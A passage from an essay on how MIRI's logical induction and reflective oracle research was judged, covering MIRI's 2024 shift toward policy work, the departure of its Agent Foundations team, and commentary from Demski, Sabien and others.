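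A later clarification on MIRI's behalf explained that it was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017 and that work on agent foundations was continuing. The cutback was therefore not a verdict on logical induction or reflective oracles. MIRI considered its most interesting public work of 2020 to be two new mathematical frameworks, one by Garrabrant and one by Kosoy.

Demski gave the closest thing to a retrospective on logical induction. He picked out his essay "Radical Probabilism", which argues that a rational reasoner may change its beliefs in ways Bayes's rule doesn't allow. He acknowledged that people could see the essay as merely explaining "the older logical induction result", but thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective. If he is right, the theorem's main benefit was to change how a few researchers think about rational belief, which is hard to detect in a list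 of citations.

Taylor and Christiano don't appear to have published a general verdict on the theorems, but their later research gives some idea of their views. Taylor helped complete the proof about the grain of truth problem, so she evidently still thought it worth finishing. Christiano concluded in 2022 that logical inductors were not good heuristic estimators, and his group at ARC pursued a different approach.

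### Running out of time

By 2024 MIRI had changed its priorities much more sharply. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that policy change and communication with the public were now its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

That June the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) praised the team's "stellar work" and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

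MIRI's explanation combines a judgement about the quality of the research with one about how much time was left to use it. The estimate of time left can change a great deal without any change in the judgement of quality. Suppose an agenda has a 50% chance of helping if researchers get another twenty years, and no chance otherwise. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of having twenty years should give the agenda a 30% chance of helping. If they lower the 60% to 10%, the agenda's chance falls to 5%. MIRI's staff did expect little time. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll about when artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most mental work) would arrive, and the median answer was nine years.

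The two judgements aren't fully independent. If a theorem leads to useful results quickly, researchers need less time, so slow progress partly reflects the research itself. One forum commenter questioned how pessimistic this should make people about theories of rational agency, pointing out that people had succeeded with similar questions over the last century and produced game theory, information theory and the theory of computation.

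A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) raised a sharper objection. MIRI wanted a pause in AI development, and the reader argued that a pause is useful because it gives people time, so MIRI should want to support research on problems it thought humanity had to solve. MIRI's strategy statement gives part of an answer. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to make humans smarter, so a lack of time was not their only concern. The reader had anticipated this and replied that smarter successors would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. On that view, a correct and clearly explained theorem is valuable even if nobody can use it now.

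Demski's plans suggest that he hadn't given up on the subject. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he reported that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he was returning to his research even though he had not yet found funding.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, gave a more favourable judgement in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, after a sceptical donor asked which of MIRI's projects had been great successes and how it could tell. He said the Agent Foundations team felt to him like "a slam dunk at the time", that it had produced a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the wider AI world. The record for these two theorems supports only part of this. Reflective oracles have become a foundation for some theorists who study idealised agents, but logical induction has mostly given people ideas that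 they then developed without it. Sabien didn't say how he could tell that the team had succeeded.
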